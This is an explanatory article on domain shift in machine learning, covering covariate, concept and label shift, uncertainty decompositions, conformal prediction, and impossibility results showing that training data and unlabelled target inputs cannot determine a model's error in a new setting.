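# Domain shift as uncertainty about where a model is valid, and why data alone rarely measure it

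## What does it mean to be uncertain about where a model is valid?

Domain shift is a difference between the setting a machine-learning model's training data came from and the setting where people use the model. Training fits the model to examples so that it can estimate an outcome from a set of inputs. If inputs and outcome are related differently in the new setting, or if the new inputs are unlike any in the examples, the estimates can be badly wrong without any sign of it in the model's output. Statisticians, physicists and machine-learning researchers each have their own terms for the problem, and they disagree about what kind of uncertainty it is.

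In particle physics, for example, a physicist can train a classifier, a program that assigns inputs to categories, to separate a rare type of collision (the signal) from common ones (the background). The training uses simulated collisions because their true categories are known, unlike those of real collisions. The physicist then applies the classifier to real collisions. The simulation is the source domain and the real experiment is the target domain. If x is the measured properties of a collision, such as the energies and directions of its particles, and y is its category, then the true probability of y given x is p(y|x) in the source and p̃(y|x) in the target. The classifier's output is the learned conditional p̂(y|x), an estimate of p(y|x). *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) lists biased simulation and miscalibration among the things that can make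 p̃ differ from p.

The classifier may also receive inputs that its training data doesn't cover. The support of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. If the simulation only includes events up to some energy and the collider produces events above it, those events lie outside the source support, and the classifier still returns a probability for them by extrapolating from the events it was trained on. The domain of validity is the set of inputs and conditions under which the learned conditional is accurate enough for its use. It can differ from the source support, because the classifier can be wrong at well-represented inputs if the simulation is biased there, and it may happen to be right slightly outside the support. The domain of validity also depends on the use, since a classifier that ranks events tolerably well may still be useless for measuring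 how often the signal occurs.

### Three ways for a setting to change

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, imagine a photographer who trains a model on animal pictures from European cities, plus some zoo elephants and giraffes, and then uses it to label her safari photos. Elephants are far more common in the safari photos, but a picture of an elephant still deserves the label "elephant", so the shift would matter little if she had unlimited training data. With limited data, the model may label elephants poorly because it had few to learn from. The density ratio, w(x) = p̃(x)/p(x), measures how much more common an input is in the target than in the source, and it is large for elephant pictures. Zebras are a worse case because the source has none,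 so the denominator is zero and more pictures from the same places would not help.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). Gruber and colleagues give the example of occupation coding, where experts read a survey respondent's short job description and assign it a code. Two experts from the same institute agreed about 71% or 84% of the time, depending on the institute, while experts from different institutes agreed 57% of the time. Each institute has its own unwritten rules for coding the same descriptions, so a model trained on one institute's codes does not transfer to another's.

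Label shift changes the class frequencies while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Suppose the physicist simulates signal and background in equal numbers, and one event's measurements are 99 times as likely under signal as under background. The event then has a 99% probability of being signal. If only one real event in a thousand is signal, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.099/(0.099 + 0.999), or about 9%, for the same measurements. So label shift generally changes p(y|x) too, but anyone who knows both sets of class frequencies can correct for the change. Label shift has little effect on the photographer's problem, because a clear picture is nearly enough to identify the species, however common it is.

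### Calibration, coverage and conformal prediction

Many models estimate their own uncertainty, and the two standard checks on these estimates are calibration and coverage. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 90% of the events assigned a 90% probability of being signal should turn out to be signal. Coverage is the share of cases in which a prediction set or interval contains the true outcome.

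Conformal prediction achieves a chosen level of coverage without assuming that the model is accurate. In the simplest version, as Haußmann and colleagues describe it, the user holds back N labelled cases from training and computes an error score for each, such as one minus the probability the classifier gave the true class. To miss the true class in at most a share δ of new cases, the user sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at rank (N+1)(1−δ), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 held-back cases and δ = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The prediction set for a new case contains every class whose score is no larger than the threshold, so an ambiguous case may get both classes and a clear one only one.

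The guarantee is an average over held-back and new cases together, and it requires them to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. No method can guarantee the same level at every x without assumptions about the distribution. For the physicist, exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail, because the held-back cases are simulated and the new ones are real. The 90th score among simulated events may be unrelated to the errors on real ones. For the same reason, a calibration check on simulated events may not show whether the model is calibrated on real ones.

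### Four gaps between a model and the truth

Haußmann and colleagues classify uncertainty by its nature and its source. Its nature can be aleatoric, meaning randomness that counts as irreducible given the model, or epistemic, meaning a lack of knowledge that is reducible in principle. The line between them depends on the model. A die roll counts as random only if the model leaves out the physics of the throw. In standard quantum mechanics, however, no richer model makes radioactive decay predictable. When classified by source, uncertainty is statistical if it shrinks as data accumulate. It is systematic if it comes from imperfect knowledge of the measurement or the theory, in which case it persists even with infinite data until someone corrects the assumptions.

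They then split epistemic uncertainty into four parts, each a distance d between conditional distributions. The choice of distance is open, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation are common. The distributions include p̂_N,α, the result of actual training on N examples, where α stands for accidents such as the random initial weights and the order of the data. Another is p̂_N, the result of an ideal fit to the same N examples, and a third is p_best, the best the chosen family of models can do with unlimited source data.

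| Part | Measure | In the collision example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training variability | Δ_train = E_α[d(p̂_N,α, p̂_N)] | Retraining on the same events from a new random start gives a different classifier | Better optimisation, or combining several models |
| Data variability | Δ_data = E_D[d(p̂_N, p_best)], averaged over datasets D of size N | A fresh batch of N simulated events gives a different classifier | More simulated events |
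| Model bias | Δ_model = d(p, p_best) | No network in the family can express the true dependence in the simulation | A richer or better-chosen family |
| Domain shift | Δ_shift = d(p, p̃) | The simulation and the real experiment differ | New data from the target, recalibration, domain knowledge |

Haußmann and colleagues offer this as a conceptual scheme and warn that the parts do not separate cleanly in practice; a larger dataset, for example, can also make optimisation more or less stable. Training variability, data variability and model bias all concern the distance between what the classifier learned and the truth about the simulation, but the learned conditional does not appear in Δ_shift. A perfect model of the simulation would therefore reduce the other three terms to zero and leave Δ_shift unchanged.

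Haußmann and colleagues class domain shift as epistemic because it concerns whether the training data are informative about the cases at hand, rather than randomness in the outcomes. The real experiment has a definite p̃(y|x), but the physicist doesn't know it. They also class domain shift as systematic because d(p, p̃) does not depend on N, the number of source examples. Another million simulated events would only sharpen the estimate of p. Information from outside the source can help, most directly a target audit, which is a labelled sample from the target domain. They call Δ_shift a natural measure but a typically unobservable one. It also stays at zero when only the inputs change, even if they move to a region without training data.

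Calling domain shift epistemic does not put it into the number that a model reports as its epistemic uncertainty. The usual split of predictive variance is

Var(y|x, D) = E_θ[Var(y|x, θ)] + Var_θ(E[y|x, θ]),

where θ ranges over the parameter values that remain plausible after training on the dataset D. The first term is the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. Both rest on source data, and p̃ enters neither, unless the modeller has built the possibility of a shift into the model beforehand. Haußmann and colleagues accordingly say that whether an estimator reports more uncertainty under a shift depends on the method.

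### Is domain uncertainty a class of its own?

*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025), a critique of current estimators, uses nearly the same scheme. It lists five sources of epistemic uncertainty instead of four because it splits model bias into the error that remains when the model family does not contain the truth and the systematic error caused by finite data and regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple). The fifth is "distributional uncertainty", the shift between training and test data, whose conditional distributions are p(y|x) and p̃(y|x).

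Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x), the spread of outcomes at a given input, and epistemic uncertainty as everything else, so domain shift counts as epistemic by default. They concede that such a leftover category is vague and of limited value. Domain shift illustrates the problem because Var(Y|x) can itself differ between source and target. If the real detector is noisier than the simulated one, the irreducible spread is larger in the target, and the physicist's ignorance of that difference is epistemic. An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty from the source may therefore be wrong in the target.

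The case for a separate class goes back at least to Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*. They acknowledge that the Bayesian framework treats mismatch between training and test data as part of model uncertainty, and they pull it out anyway, because different sources of uncertainty call for different actions: an unfamiliar input is a reason to collect training data from wherever it came from, and an input where the classes truly overlap is not. Formally, they insert a layer into the standard prediction formula,

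P(y|x, D) = ∫∫ p(y|μ) p(μ|x, θ) p(θ|D) dμ dθ,

where μ is a list of class probabilities. The factor p(y|μ) carries data uncertainty, p(θ|D) carries model uncertainty, and the new factor p(μ|x, θ) carries distributional uncertainty. Their network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over such lists with one positive parameter per class. With three classes, the parameters (100, 100, 100) and (1, 1, 1) both give an average prediction of one third for each class. But the first distribution is tightly concentrated, which amounts to confidence that the case is a toss-up, and the second is flat, so that any list of probabilities is as good as any other. An ordinary classifier reports only the average and loses the difference.

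Malinin and Gales obtained this behaviour by training the network to give flat outputs on examples from outside the training distribution. They tested it on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input came from a distribution other than the training one, and their method beat earlier ones on two standard image datasets. But the network learns what counts as unfamiliar partly from the outside examples that the modeller picks. Both they and Jiménez and colleagues use the term "distributional uncertainty", but Malinin and Gales's quantity depends only on the input, so it concerns unfamiliar inputs, whereas Jiménez and colleagues define the term with a change in p(y|x) in mind, and either can occur without the other.

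In *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) also distinguish kinds of uncertainty by how far the input lies from the training data. A blurred photograph of a dog raises domain-shift uncertainty in a network that sorts cats from dogs, because the network can still extract something relevant from it. If the photograph shows a bird, nothing the network learned applies, and the uncertainty is out-of-domain. Adding blurred dogs to the training set would help with the first problem, but neither available answer is right for the bird, so the designer has to add a category or let the system decline to answer. Gawlikowski and colleagues still assign both kinds to model uncertainty, along with part of the uncertainty about ordinary inputs. They assign errors and noise in measurement systems to data uncertainty, which they treat as irreducible.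 This does not fit the physics case well, because a physicist can fix a miscalibrated detector.

*Position* (Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando, ICML 2026), the most recent proposal, goes furthest. It argues that any meaningful analysis needs three sources of uncertainty: domain, epistemic and aleatoric. A model of p(y|x, D) gives an answer for any x, but no information about whether x is a sensible input. The paper therefore proposes also modelling p(x|D), the probability of the input given the training data, and holds that the product of the two, the joint distribution p(x, y|D), captures all sources of uncertainty. The first half of this, adding p(x|D), seems right, because it is useful to know when an input is implausible and p(y|x, D) alone cannot express that.

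The claim to completeness is harder to accept because both factors are conditional on the source data. If p(y|x) changes at an ordinary input, the joint distribution computed from those factors stays the same.

Whether uncertainty is called epistemic or aleatoric matters mostly for deciding which data to collect next. Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, and active-learning systems, which choose their own training examples, therefore collect more data where epistemic uncertainty is high. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that this definition conflicts with the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is the information that a hidden fact about the world would give about the outcome. The proof uses a toy example with two inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden fair coin J. Labels at input 0 are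 coin flips unrelated to J, and the label at input 1 equals J. All the training data are at input 0, but the user wants a prediction at input 1. The uncertainty there is one full bit, and none of it is aleatoric, because anyone who knew J would predict perfectly. Yet J is not identifiable from the training distribution, meaning that no amount of data from input 0 can determine its value, while a single label from input 1 reveals it.

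Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. Domain shift, as Haußmann and colleagues describe it, belongs to the second part. Their definition of "epistemic" is consistent with the proof, since it allows for better modelling and theory as well as more data. But a physicist who takes the word to mean only "reducible with more data" will generate more simulated events without reducing the uncertainty from domain shift.

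When source and target overlap only a little, source data can still be slow to reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the label at input 1 differs from J 10% of the time. By Young's bounds, ten labels from input 1 cut the epistemic uncertainty to under 2% of its starting value. If the user instead samples from a source in which one example in 10,000 comes from input 1, at least a quarter of the uncertainty remains after 7,800 examples.

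## Which part of a shift can be observed?

A single target label can be worth thousands of source examples, but labels take time and money to collect, and someone who has just moved a model to a new setting often has only the new inputs. It is easiest to see how much those inputs reveal by measuring the whole shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(q, r) is the average of log(q(x)/r(x)) over draws x from the distribution q, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when q produces outcomes that have zero probability under r.

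The joint probability of an input and its outcome is the probability of the input times the probability of the outcome given the input. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the target gives the chain rule:

KL(p̃(x, y), p(x, y)) = KL(p̃(x), p(x)) + E_x∼p̃[KL(p̃(y|x), p(y|x))].

The input term compares only inputs. The conditional term is Δ_shift, with KL divergence as the distance, averaged over target inputs. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) applies the same rule to longer causal chains, with one term for each variable's dependence on its direct causes.

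Suppose inputs are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 0 in the source and mean 1 in the target. In the source, y is x plus unit-variance normal noise, and in the target it is x + c plus the same noise, for a constant c. The KL divergence between two unit-variance normals is half the squared distance between their means, so the input term is 0.5 nats and the conditional term is c²/2 nats. A user can estimate the input term by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, since its odds approximate the density ratio w(x). In this example log w(x) = x − 0.5, which averages to 0.5 over target inputs. But the distribution of target inputs doesn't depend on c, so a user can't tell from unlabelled inputs, however many they collect, whether the total shift is 0.5 nats (c = 0) or 5 nats (c = 3).

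Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, make the same split using the mutual information between a case and the domain it came from. They call the two parts covariate shift and concept shift, and point out that the amount of concept shift depends on which features count as inputs. In one of their examples, a model learns to predict cholesterol from blood pressure, but the training patients all came in with chest pain, so the model overestimates cholesterol at any given blood pressure. If chest pain alone decided who entered the training data, adding it to the inputs removes the concept shift, because patients who match on blood pressure and chest pain have the same distribution of cholesterol in both settings. But the training data contain nobody without chest pain, so adding it replaces the concept shift with a gap in the support.

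### Why Δ_shift is not the model's error

Even a user who knew Δ_shift exactly would not know how wrong the model is. Suppose the law is y = sin x in both settings, so Δ_shift = 0. The source inputs are spread evenly over [0, 0.5], and the model is a least-squares line. The line is within 0.007 of sin x everywhere on that interval, but at x = 3 it predicts about 2.89, while the true value is 0.14.

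The quantity that matters to the user is the deployed error,

E_x∼p̃[d(p̂(y|x), p̃(y|x))],

the average distance over target inputs between the learned conditional and the target's true one. With KL as the distance, this is what Federici and colleagues call the test error. For a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as total variation, the deployed error is at most E_x∼p̃[d(p̂, p)] + E_x∼p̃[d(p, p̃)]. The second of these is Δ_shift. The first is the model's error about the source relation, but at target inputs, and a test on held-back source data only measures that error at source inputs. In the sine example all of the error comes from there.

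The deployed error can also be smaller than Δ_shift. In the normal-distribution example, suppose the learned conditional is N(x + b, 1), where b is a bias. The model's error is then b²/2 in the source and (c − b)²/2 when deployed, while Δ_shift is c²/2 whatever b is. The deployed error is guaranteed to equal Δ_shift only if the model is perfect in the source (b = 0). A model with b = c is perfect in the target, but no model can be perfect in both, because the two errors add up to at least c²/4. Federici and colleagues prove more generally that the sum of the source and target errors is at least a fixed multiple of the concept shift. A flexible model that fits the source closely must therefore make errors in the target whenever there is any concept shift.

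### Inputs that the source never produced

Δ_shift has no definite value outside the source support. Chen and Xia (2026) prove this in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* by taking a region with zero probability in the source and positive probability in the target, and setting the source's conditional probability there to an arbitrary constant between 0 and 1. The altered function still satisfies the definition of conditional probability, which constrains p(y|x) only where source inputs occur. If 20% of target inputs fall in that region, the average of p(y|x) over target inputs can change by up to 0.2 without contradicting any source data.

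So we can say that Δ_shift = 0 at x = 3 only because we know from outside the data that one formula governs both settings. A curve that follows the sine up to 0.5 and then continues in a straight line would fit the source data equally well. With that curve, the model's prediction at x = 3 would be off by about 0.2 instead of 2.75. The input term is infinite in both cases because the source never produces x = 3, so it shows that the input is new but not how wrong the extrapolation is.

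### What a user can estimate, and when

What a user can learn about a shift depends on which data are available.

| Data available | Input term | Conditional term (Δ_shift) | Deployed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled source data only, before deployment | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Also unlabelled target inputs | Can be estimated | Unknown without further assumptions | Unknown without further assumptions |
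| Also target labels | Can be estimated | Can be estimated where inputs overlap, if the relation is smooth | Can be estimated by scoring the predictions |

Before deployment, the user's beliefs about the shift have to come from domain knowledge or earlier shifts. After deployment, the user can estimate the change in the input distribution from unlabelled inputs. Impossibility theorems rule out learning more from those inputs without assumptions about how the distribution of labels given inputs in the new domain is related to the one in the training domain.

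With labels from the target domain, the user can estimate the deployed error directly, without knowing anything about the source. If the model is right in 80% of cases, 400 randomly chosen labelled cases are enough to estimate that accuracy with a standard error of two percentage points. For a full predictive distribution, the user can average −log p̂(y|x) over the labelled cases. This average estimates the deployed error in KL plus the entropy of the outcomes given x, which is about 1.42 nats for unit normal noise. The user can't separate the two without knowing how noisy the outcomes are, but the entropy cancels when comparing two models on the same cases.

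Labels help less with Δ_shift itself. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) considers tests of whether two labelled samples share the same p(y|x). If the inputs are continuous, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate at the chosen level for all distributions has no power, meaning that its chance of detecting a real change is no higher than that level. Roughly, this is because no two cases have exactly the same x, so a p(y|x) that varies sharply between neighbouring inputs could always explain a difference in their outcomes. The proof builds on a 2020 theorem by Shah and Peters about conditional independence. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) restates that theorem and uses smoothness assumptions to get around it.

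With such assumptions, labels from both domains can at least show what changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the example of a model trained in West Virginia that performs worse in Maryland, where there are enough labels to evaluate a model but too few to train one. The method compares the model's expected loss at each x under the two states' conditionals, averaged over a shared distribution of inputs that both states produce. If the losses differ, p(y|x) has changed, and the user may need Maryland labels to retrain. The rest of the drop comes from the change in inputs. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that joint observations of features and labels from both domains are enough to estimate the target's density relative to the source, provided that the target produces nothing that has zero probability under the source.

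### Estimating concept shift with labels from both domains

Two recent papers estimate concept shift directly, and both need labelled samples from the source and the target. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, pools equal numbers of cases from the two domains and trains two classifiers to predict which domain each case came from, one using only x and the other using x and y. If adding y improves the prediction, p(y|x) must differ between the domains. The estimate is the first classifier's average log loss on held-out cases minus the second's, and it ranges in principle from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If two institutes received the same job descriptions and applied fixed coding rules that disagreed on 30% of them, the true value would be 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21 nats.

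Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets. Only this estimator and a nearest-neighbour estimator of the same quantity separated concept shift from covariate shift perfectly. The others included exchange scores, which come from training a model on each dataset and testing it on the other. On a benchmark where p(y|x) never changed, the exchange score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the two sets of inputs moved apart. Oda treats this rise as a false signal, which is correct if the goal is to detect a change in p(y|x). But the swapped model's errors are real, and a user about to deploy it would want to know about them.

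The estimator also becomes less sensitive to concept shift as the inputs separate. Both classifiers predict the same binary variable, so the input term and the concept term can't add up to more than ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. On INSECTS, a benchmark with documented changes over time, the input term was 0.26 to 0.31 nats, which leaves at most 0.38 to 0.43 for concept shift. Oda measured 0.13 to 0.24. If the inputs don't overlap, the concept term is zero even if the labels changed. Oda therefore recommends deferring the decision when the input term is large instead of concluding that nothing changed.

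Chen and Xia avoid the zero by comparing neighbouring inputs instead of identical ones. They first compute an optimal transport plan, which is the cheapest way to move the source inputs onto the target inputs, with a small entropy penalty that makes the plan unique. The plan gives a weight γ_ij to each pair of a source case i and a target case j, and most of the weight goes to pairs that are close together. Their estimate of concept shift is the weighted average distance between the paired labels,

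Ŝ = Σ_ij γ_ij |y_i − ỹ_j|.

This measure is defined even when the supports differ, but it counts label noise as shift, because two noisy labels differ even when drawn from the same distribution. Chen and Xia prove that the resulting bias lies between zero and the sum of the two domains' irreducible root-mean-square errors. To measure the bias, they drew 10,000 cases per domain with identical input distributions, added 1.0 to every target label so that the true shift was 1.0, and varied the standard deviation σ of the noise.

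| Noise σ | Average estimate (truth 1.0) | Upper limit on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.49 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.45 | 4.0 |
| 10.0 | 11.35 | 20.0 |

The bias stays within the proven limit, but the limit is too loose to be useful when the noise is large. The average distance between two independent draws from the same normal distribution is 2σ/√π, so at σ = 10 the estimator would return about 11.3 even with no shift. The test also used unshifted inputs, so it doesn't show how the estimator behaves when the supports differ, which is the case it was designed for.

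In that case the definition itself differs from Δ_shift. In the normal example, the optimal transport plan moves every source input up by 1, so it pairs x with x + 1. The paired outcomes have means x and x + 1 + c, so Chen and Xia's measure (with a negligible entropy penalty) is |1 + c|. This makes it a poor test of whether p(y|x) changed. It equals 1 when p(y|x) has not changed, and it equals 0 when c = −1, even though the mean outcome at every x has then dropped by 1.

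Chen and Xia's measure works better for its original purpose, bounding the target error. For absolute error, the bound is the sum of the source error, the transport distance between the inputs times the model's steepest slope, and the concept term. For the straight line used at x = 3, these are about 0.00, 2.65 and 0.14, which gives a bound of 2.79, compared with an actual error of 2.75. On data from a contest to predict enzyme stability, the estimated bound also followed the test error across 120 unseen enzyme families. Chen and Xia conclude that large concept shift between families caused the contestants' failures, but this is less certain because noise and the distance between paired inputs also raise the concept term. Computing the bound requires target labels, which are enough to measure the error directly, but the bound adds a breakdown of where the error may come from.

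### Can unlabelled data measure distributional uncertainty?

In *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data*, Williams, De Martini and colleagues (2024) study segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road or vegetation to every pixel of an image. They divide distributional uncertainty into uncertainty from unknown classes and uncertainty from known classes with an unfamiliar appearance, and they argue that the data alone are enough to estimate both. This claim seems to conflict with the points above.

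Their network learns from labelled images of city streets and unlabelled images of the target domain, such as the Scottish Highlands. During training, the system crops and recolours each target image in two different ways and segments both versions. A pixel is consistent if it gets the same class in both. The system then sets a threshold so that the share of pixels it treats as certain equals the share that are consistent. It trains the network to make the certain pixels more consistent. In one of their images, a horse stands in the road. The network has no class for horses and segments it poorly, but marks those pixels as uncertain.

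Unlabelled images can reveal that a horse looks unlike anything in the labelled images, because appearance is a fact about x. Whether the network's answer is wrong depends on y, which unlabelled images do not include, so the method relies on the hypothesis that consistent pixels tend to be correct. This hypothesis can fail. When Williams and colleagues trained the target features with the consistency objective alone, the features tended to collapse onto a few of the known classes, and the network became almost perfectly consistent but mostly wrong. They prevented the collapse by forcing the features to spread out and by making the two segmentation branches different. Both remedies are the designers' choices about what good features look like and do not come from the unlabelled images.

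Neither of their two components includes concept shift. Suppose the city annotators label low roadside greenery as vegetation, but the vehicle's operators in the Highlands need it labelled as terrain. The images are the same under either convention, so the network's certainty would be too, but all its labels for that greenery would be wrong under the second convention.

Williams's blog post *Distributional Uncertainty* classifies uncertainty from unknown classes as aleatoric if the model's list of classes is fixed, and as epistemic if the designer adds an "undefined" class. Treating it as aleatoric allows methods that need only one pass through the network, but it does not change what information the inputs contain.

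In the hardest of three target domains, the method beat the best alternatives by up to 10.7% on the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well uncertainty separates wrong pixels from right ones. This is good evidence that consistency tracked accuracy on those images. Williams and colleagues had to label test images from all three target domains by hand to obtain it.

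## Why do training data and unlabelled new inputs not settle the question?

Labelling target cases by hand, as Williams and colleagues did, is expensive, but source data and unlabelled target inputs cannot replace it without further assumptions. Suppose a user has enough of both to know the source distribution p(x, y) and the distribution of target inputs p̃(x) exactly. The target labels could still match the classifier's predictions at every input or at none, and the user would see the same data either way, so the accuracy on target cases could be anything from 0 to 100%.

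Researchers who design methods for this situation usually acknowledge from the start that training data and unlabelled inputs don't settle the question. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) describes the problem as ill-posed under arbitrary shift, and *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) explains that the observed data may not identify such a shift. The researchers then assume that something stays the same, often by allowing only covariate shift or only label shift. Sparse joint shift is a looser assumption that lets the label and a few features change together, while the distribution of the remaining features given those stays the same.

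### The same data with two different error rates

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that estimating the accuracy is no easier than learning the whole target conditional p̃(y|x) if the method has to work for every classifier. By Proposition 1, the accuracy is identifiable if and only if p̃(y|x) is. Identifying either one therefore requires that the source distribution, the target inputs and the user's assumptions about the shift together leave only one possible p̃(y|x).

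The "if" part holds because anyone who knows p̃(x) and p̃(y|x) can compute the error of any classifier. For the "only if" part, suppose two candidates for p̃(y|x), A and B, both fit everything the user has observed but differ at some target inputs. A classifier could then predict class 0 wherever A gives class 1 a higher probability than B does, and class 1 wherever A gives it a lower one. At every input where the candidates differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under A than under B, so its error rate is higher under A. The user can't tell which candidate is true and therefore can't know the error rate.

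Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two classes on a line. To put numbers on their example, suppose the classes are equally common in the source, with inputs distributed as N(0, 1) for class 0 and N(2, 1) for class 1. The target inputs follow a mixture of 90% N(0, 1) and 10% N(2, 1). We want to know how often a classifier that predicts class 1 when x exceeds 2 is wrong in the target.

If the user assumes label shift, 90% of target cases are class 0 and 10% are class 1. About 2.3% of class 0 inputs exceed 2, and half of class 1 inputs fall below it, so the error is 0.9 × 0.023 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 7%. If the user assumes covariate shift, the probability of class 1 at each x is the same as in the source, 1/(1 + e^(2−2x)). Averaging the classifier's chance of being wrong over the target inputs gives an error of about 22%. The differences below 0 and above 2 cancel out, so the net difference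 comes from inputs between 0 and 2. The classifier assigns these inputs to class 0, but they are more likely to be class 1 under covariate shift than under label shift. At x = 1.5, for example, the probability of class 1 is 73% under covariate shift and 23% under label shift.

| Classifier | Target error under label shift | Target error under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 if x exceeds 0 | 45.2% | 30.6% |
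| Class 1 if x exceeds 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Class 1 if x exceeds 2 | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| Always class 0 | 10.0% | 28.0% |

The user can't choose the better classifier either. The best cut in the source is at 1. Moving it to 2 more than halves the target error under label shift but raises it by over a third under covariate shift. Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift, since a method that is right under one of these assumptions will be wrong under the other.

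They also state that the two errors differ for every classifier, which is not true: with the cut at 1, both are 15.9%. Write n₀ and n₂ for the densities of the two classes, and for any set of inputs A let H(A) = ∫_A n₀(x)n₂(x)/p(x) dx. The error under covariate shift minus the error under label shift is then

0.4 × [H(inputs called class 0) − H(inputs called class 1)].

The function inside the integral is symmetric about x = 1, so the two terms cancel when the cut is placed there. In the published proof, one term has the wrong sign, so both appear to have the same sign. Proposition 1 still holds because it needs only one classifier whose errors differ. A user who cuts at 1 still doesn't know whether the error is 15.9%, because the real shift may be neither a pure label shift nor a pure covariate shift.

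### Similar inputs and a shared labelling rule

Perhaps the user can get by with weaker assumptions, such as that the target inputs look much like the source inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied which assumptions guarantee that a user can learn a good target classifier from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. They started from a known bound, which holds for every rule h in the family of rules that the user considers:

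target error of h ≤ source error of h + d + λ.

Here d measures the distance between the two input distributions, and the user can estimate it without labels. It is twice the largest difference between source and target in the probability of any region where two rules in the family disagree. The best joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the family achieves. If λ is small, some rule works well in both settings.

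In one of their examples, d is close to zero, yet a source-trained classifier fails almost completely. The example has 2k points on a line, alternating between target and source and starting with a target point. All k source points have label 0, and all k target points have label 1. The family consists of threshold rules, which predict 1 to the left of a cut and 0 from the cut onwards, so any two rules disagree on an interval. The numbers of source and target points in an interval differ by at most one, so its source and target probabilities differ by at most 1/k, and d = 2/k. Covariate shift also holds, because no point has two different labels.

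A threshold rule that is perfect on the source can't have its cut to the right of the first source point. It therefore gets at most one target point right and errs on at least 1 − 1/k of the target. With k = 100, d is only 0.02 and the target error is at least 99%. Moving the cut to the right corrects target points but spoils a source point for each further one it corrects, so λ is also 1 − 1/k. (Ben-David and colleagues give slightly different constants, which doesn't affect the argument.)

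The bound is correct here, but the user can't compute it. Suppose all the target points had label 0 instead. A rule that predicts 0 everywhere would then be perfect in both settings, and λ would be 0. The source labels and the target inputs are the same as before, so the user can't tell whether λ is 0 or 0.99 without target labels.

A more flexible family doesn't remove the difficulty. If the family also contained a rule that predicts 1 at exactly the target points, λ would be 0 under either labelling. But two rules in the family would then disagree at every target point and at no source point, so d would rise to its maximum of 2. The user would at least get a warning from the inputs, but would still not know which labelling is true.

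Ben-David and colleagues prove a general version of the example. For any positive limit on d, however small, there are source and target input distributions within that limit on which every learning algorithm can fail, even under covariate shift. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target gives an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The proof uses two labellings that agree on every source point and disagree on every target point. Any classifier's target errors under the two labellings add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. They prove a matching result for covariate shift with a small λ but no limit on d. By the bound, a small d and a small λ together are sufficient, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing.

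The source and target in the examples have no points in common, but the argument doesn't require this. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the source could give every target point a tiny probability. The supports would then coincide, but a sample of realistic size would almost certainly miss those points.

They also show that reweighting, a common remedy, can do great harm. It gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and all target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold rule for the source cuts at 0.7, so it predicts 0 for the whole target. After reweighting, only the source examples between 0.9 and 1 count, so the new rule predicts 1 there. If the source labels carry over to the target, reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to 0.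 If every target label is 0, it raises the error from 0 to 100%. The second case violates the covariate shift assumption, but the user sees the same data in both.

### When the source covers every target input

Suppose the source covers the target well and p(y|x) is the same in both. With unlimited source data, the user could look up the label of every target input. But Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples a user needs can grow without bound as the number of possible inputs grows.

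Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the result exactly. No input is more than twice as common in the target as in the source, and the user knows a very simple family of rules that contains a perfect rule for the target. The user wants an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For some such families, no algorithm can achieve this if the number of source and target examples together is below

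√((1 − 2(ε + δ))|X|),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, so with ε = δ = 0.1 the user may need about 870 trillion examples. The difficulty is that a sample of ordinary size hardly ever contains the same input twice. Covariate shift only requires identical inputs to have the same distribution of labels, and the user has almost no identical inputs to compare.

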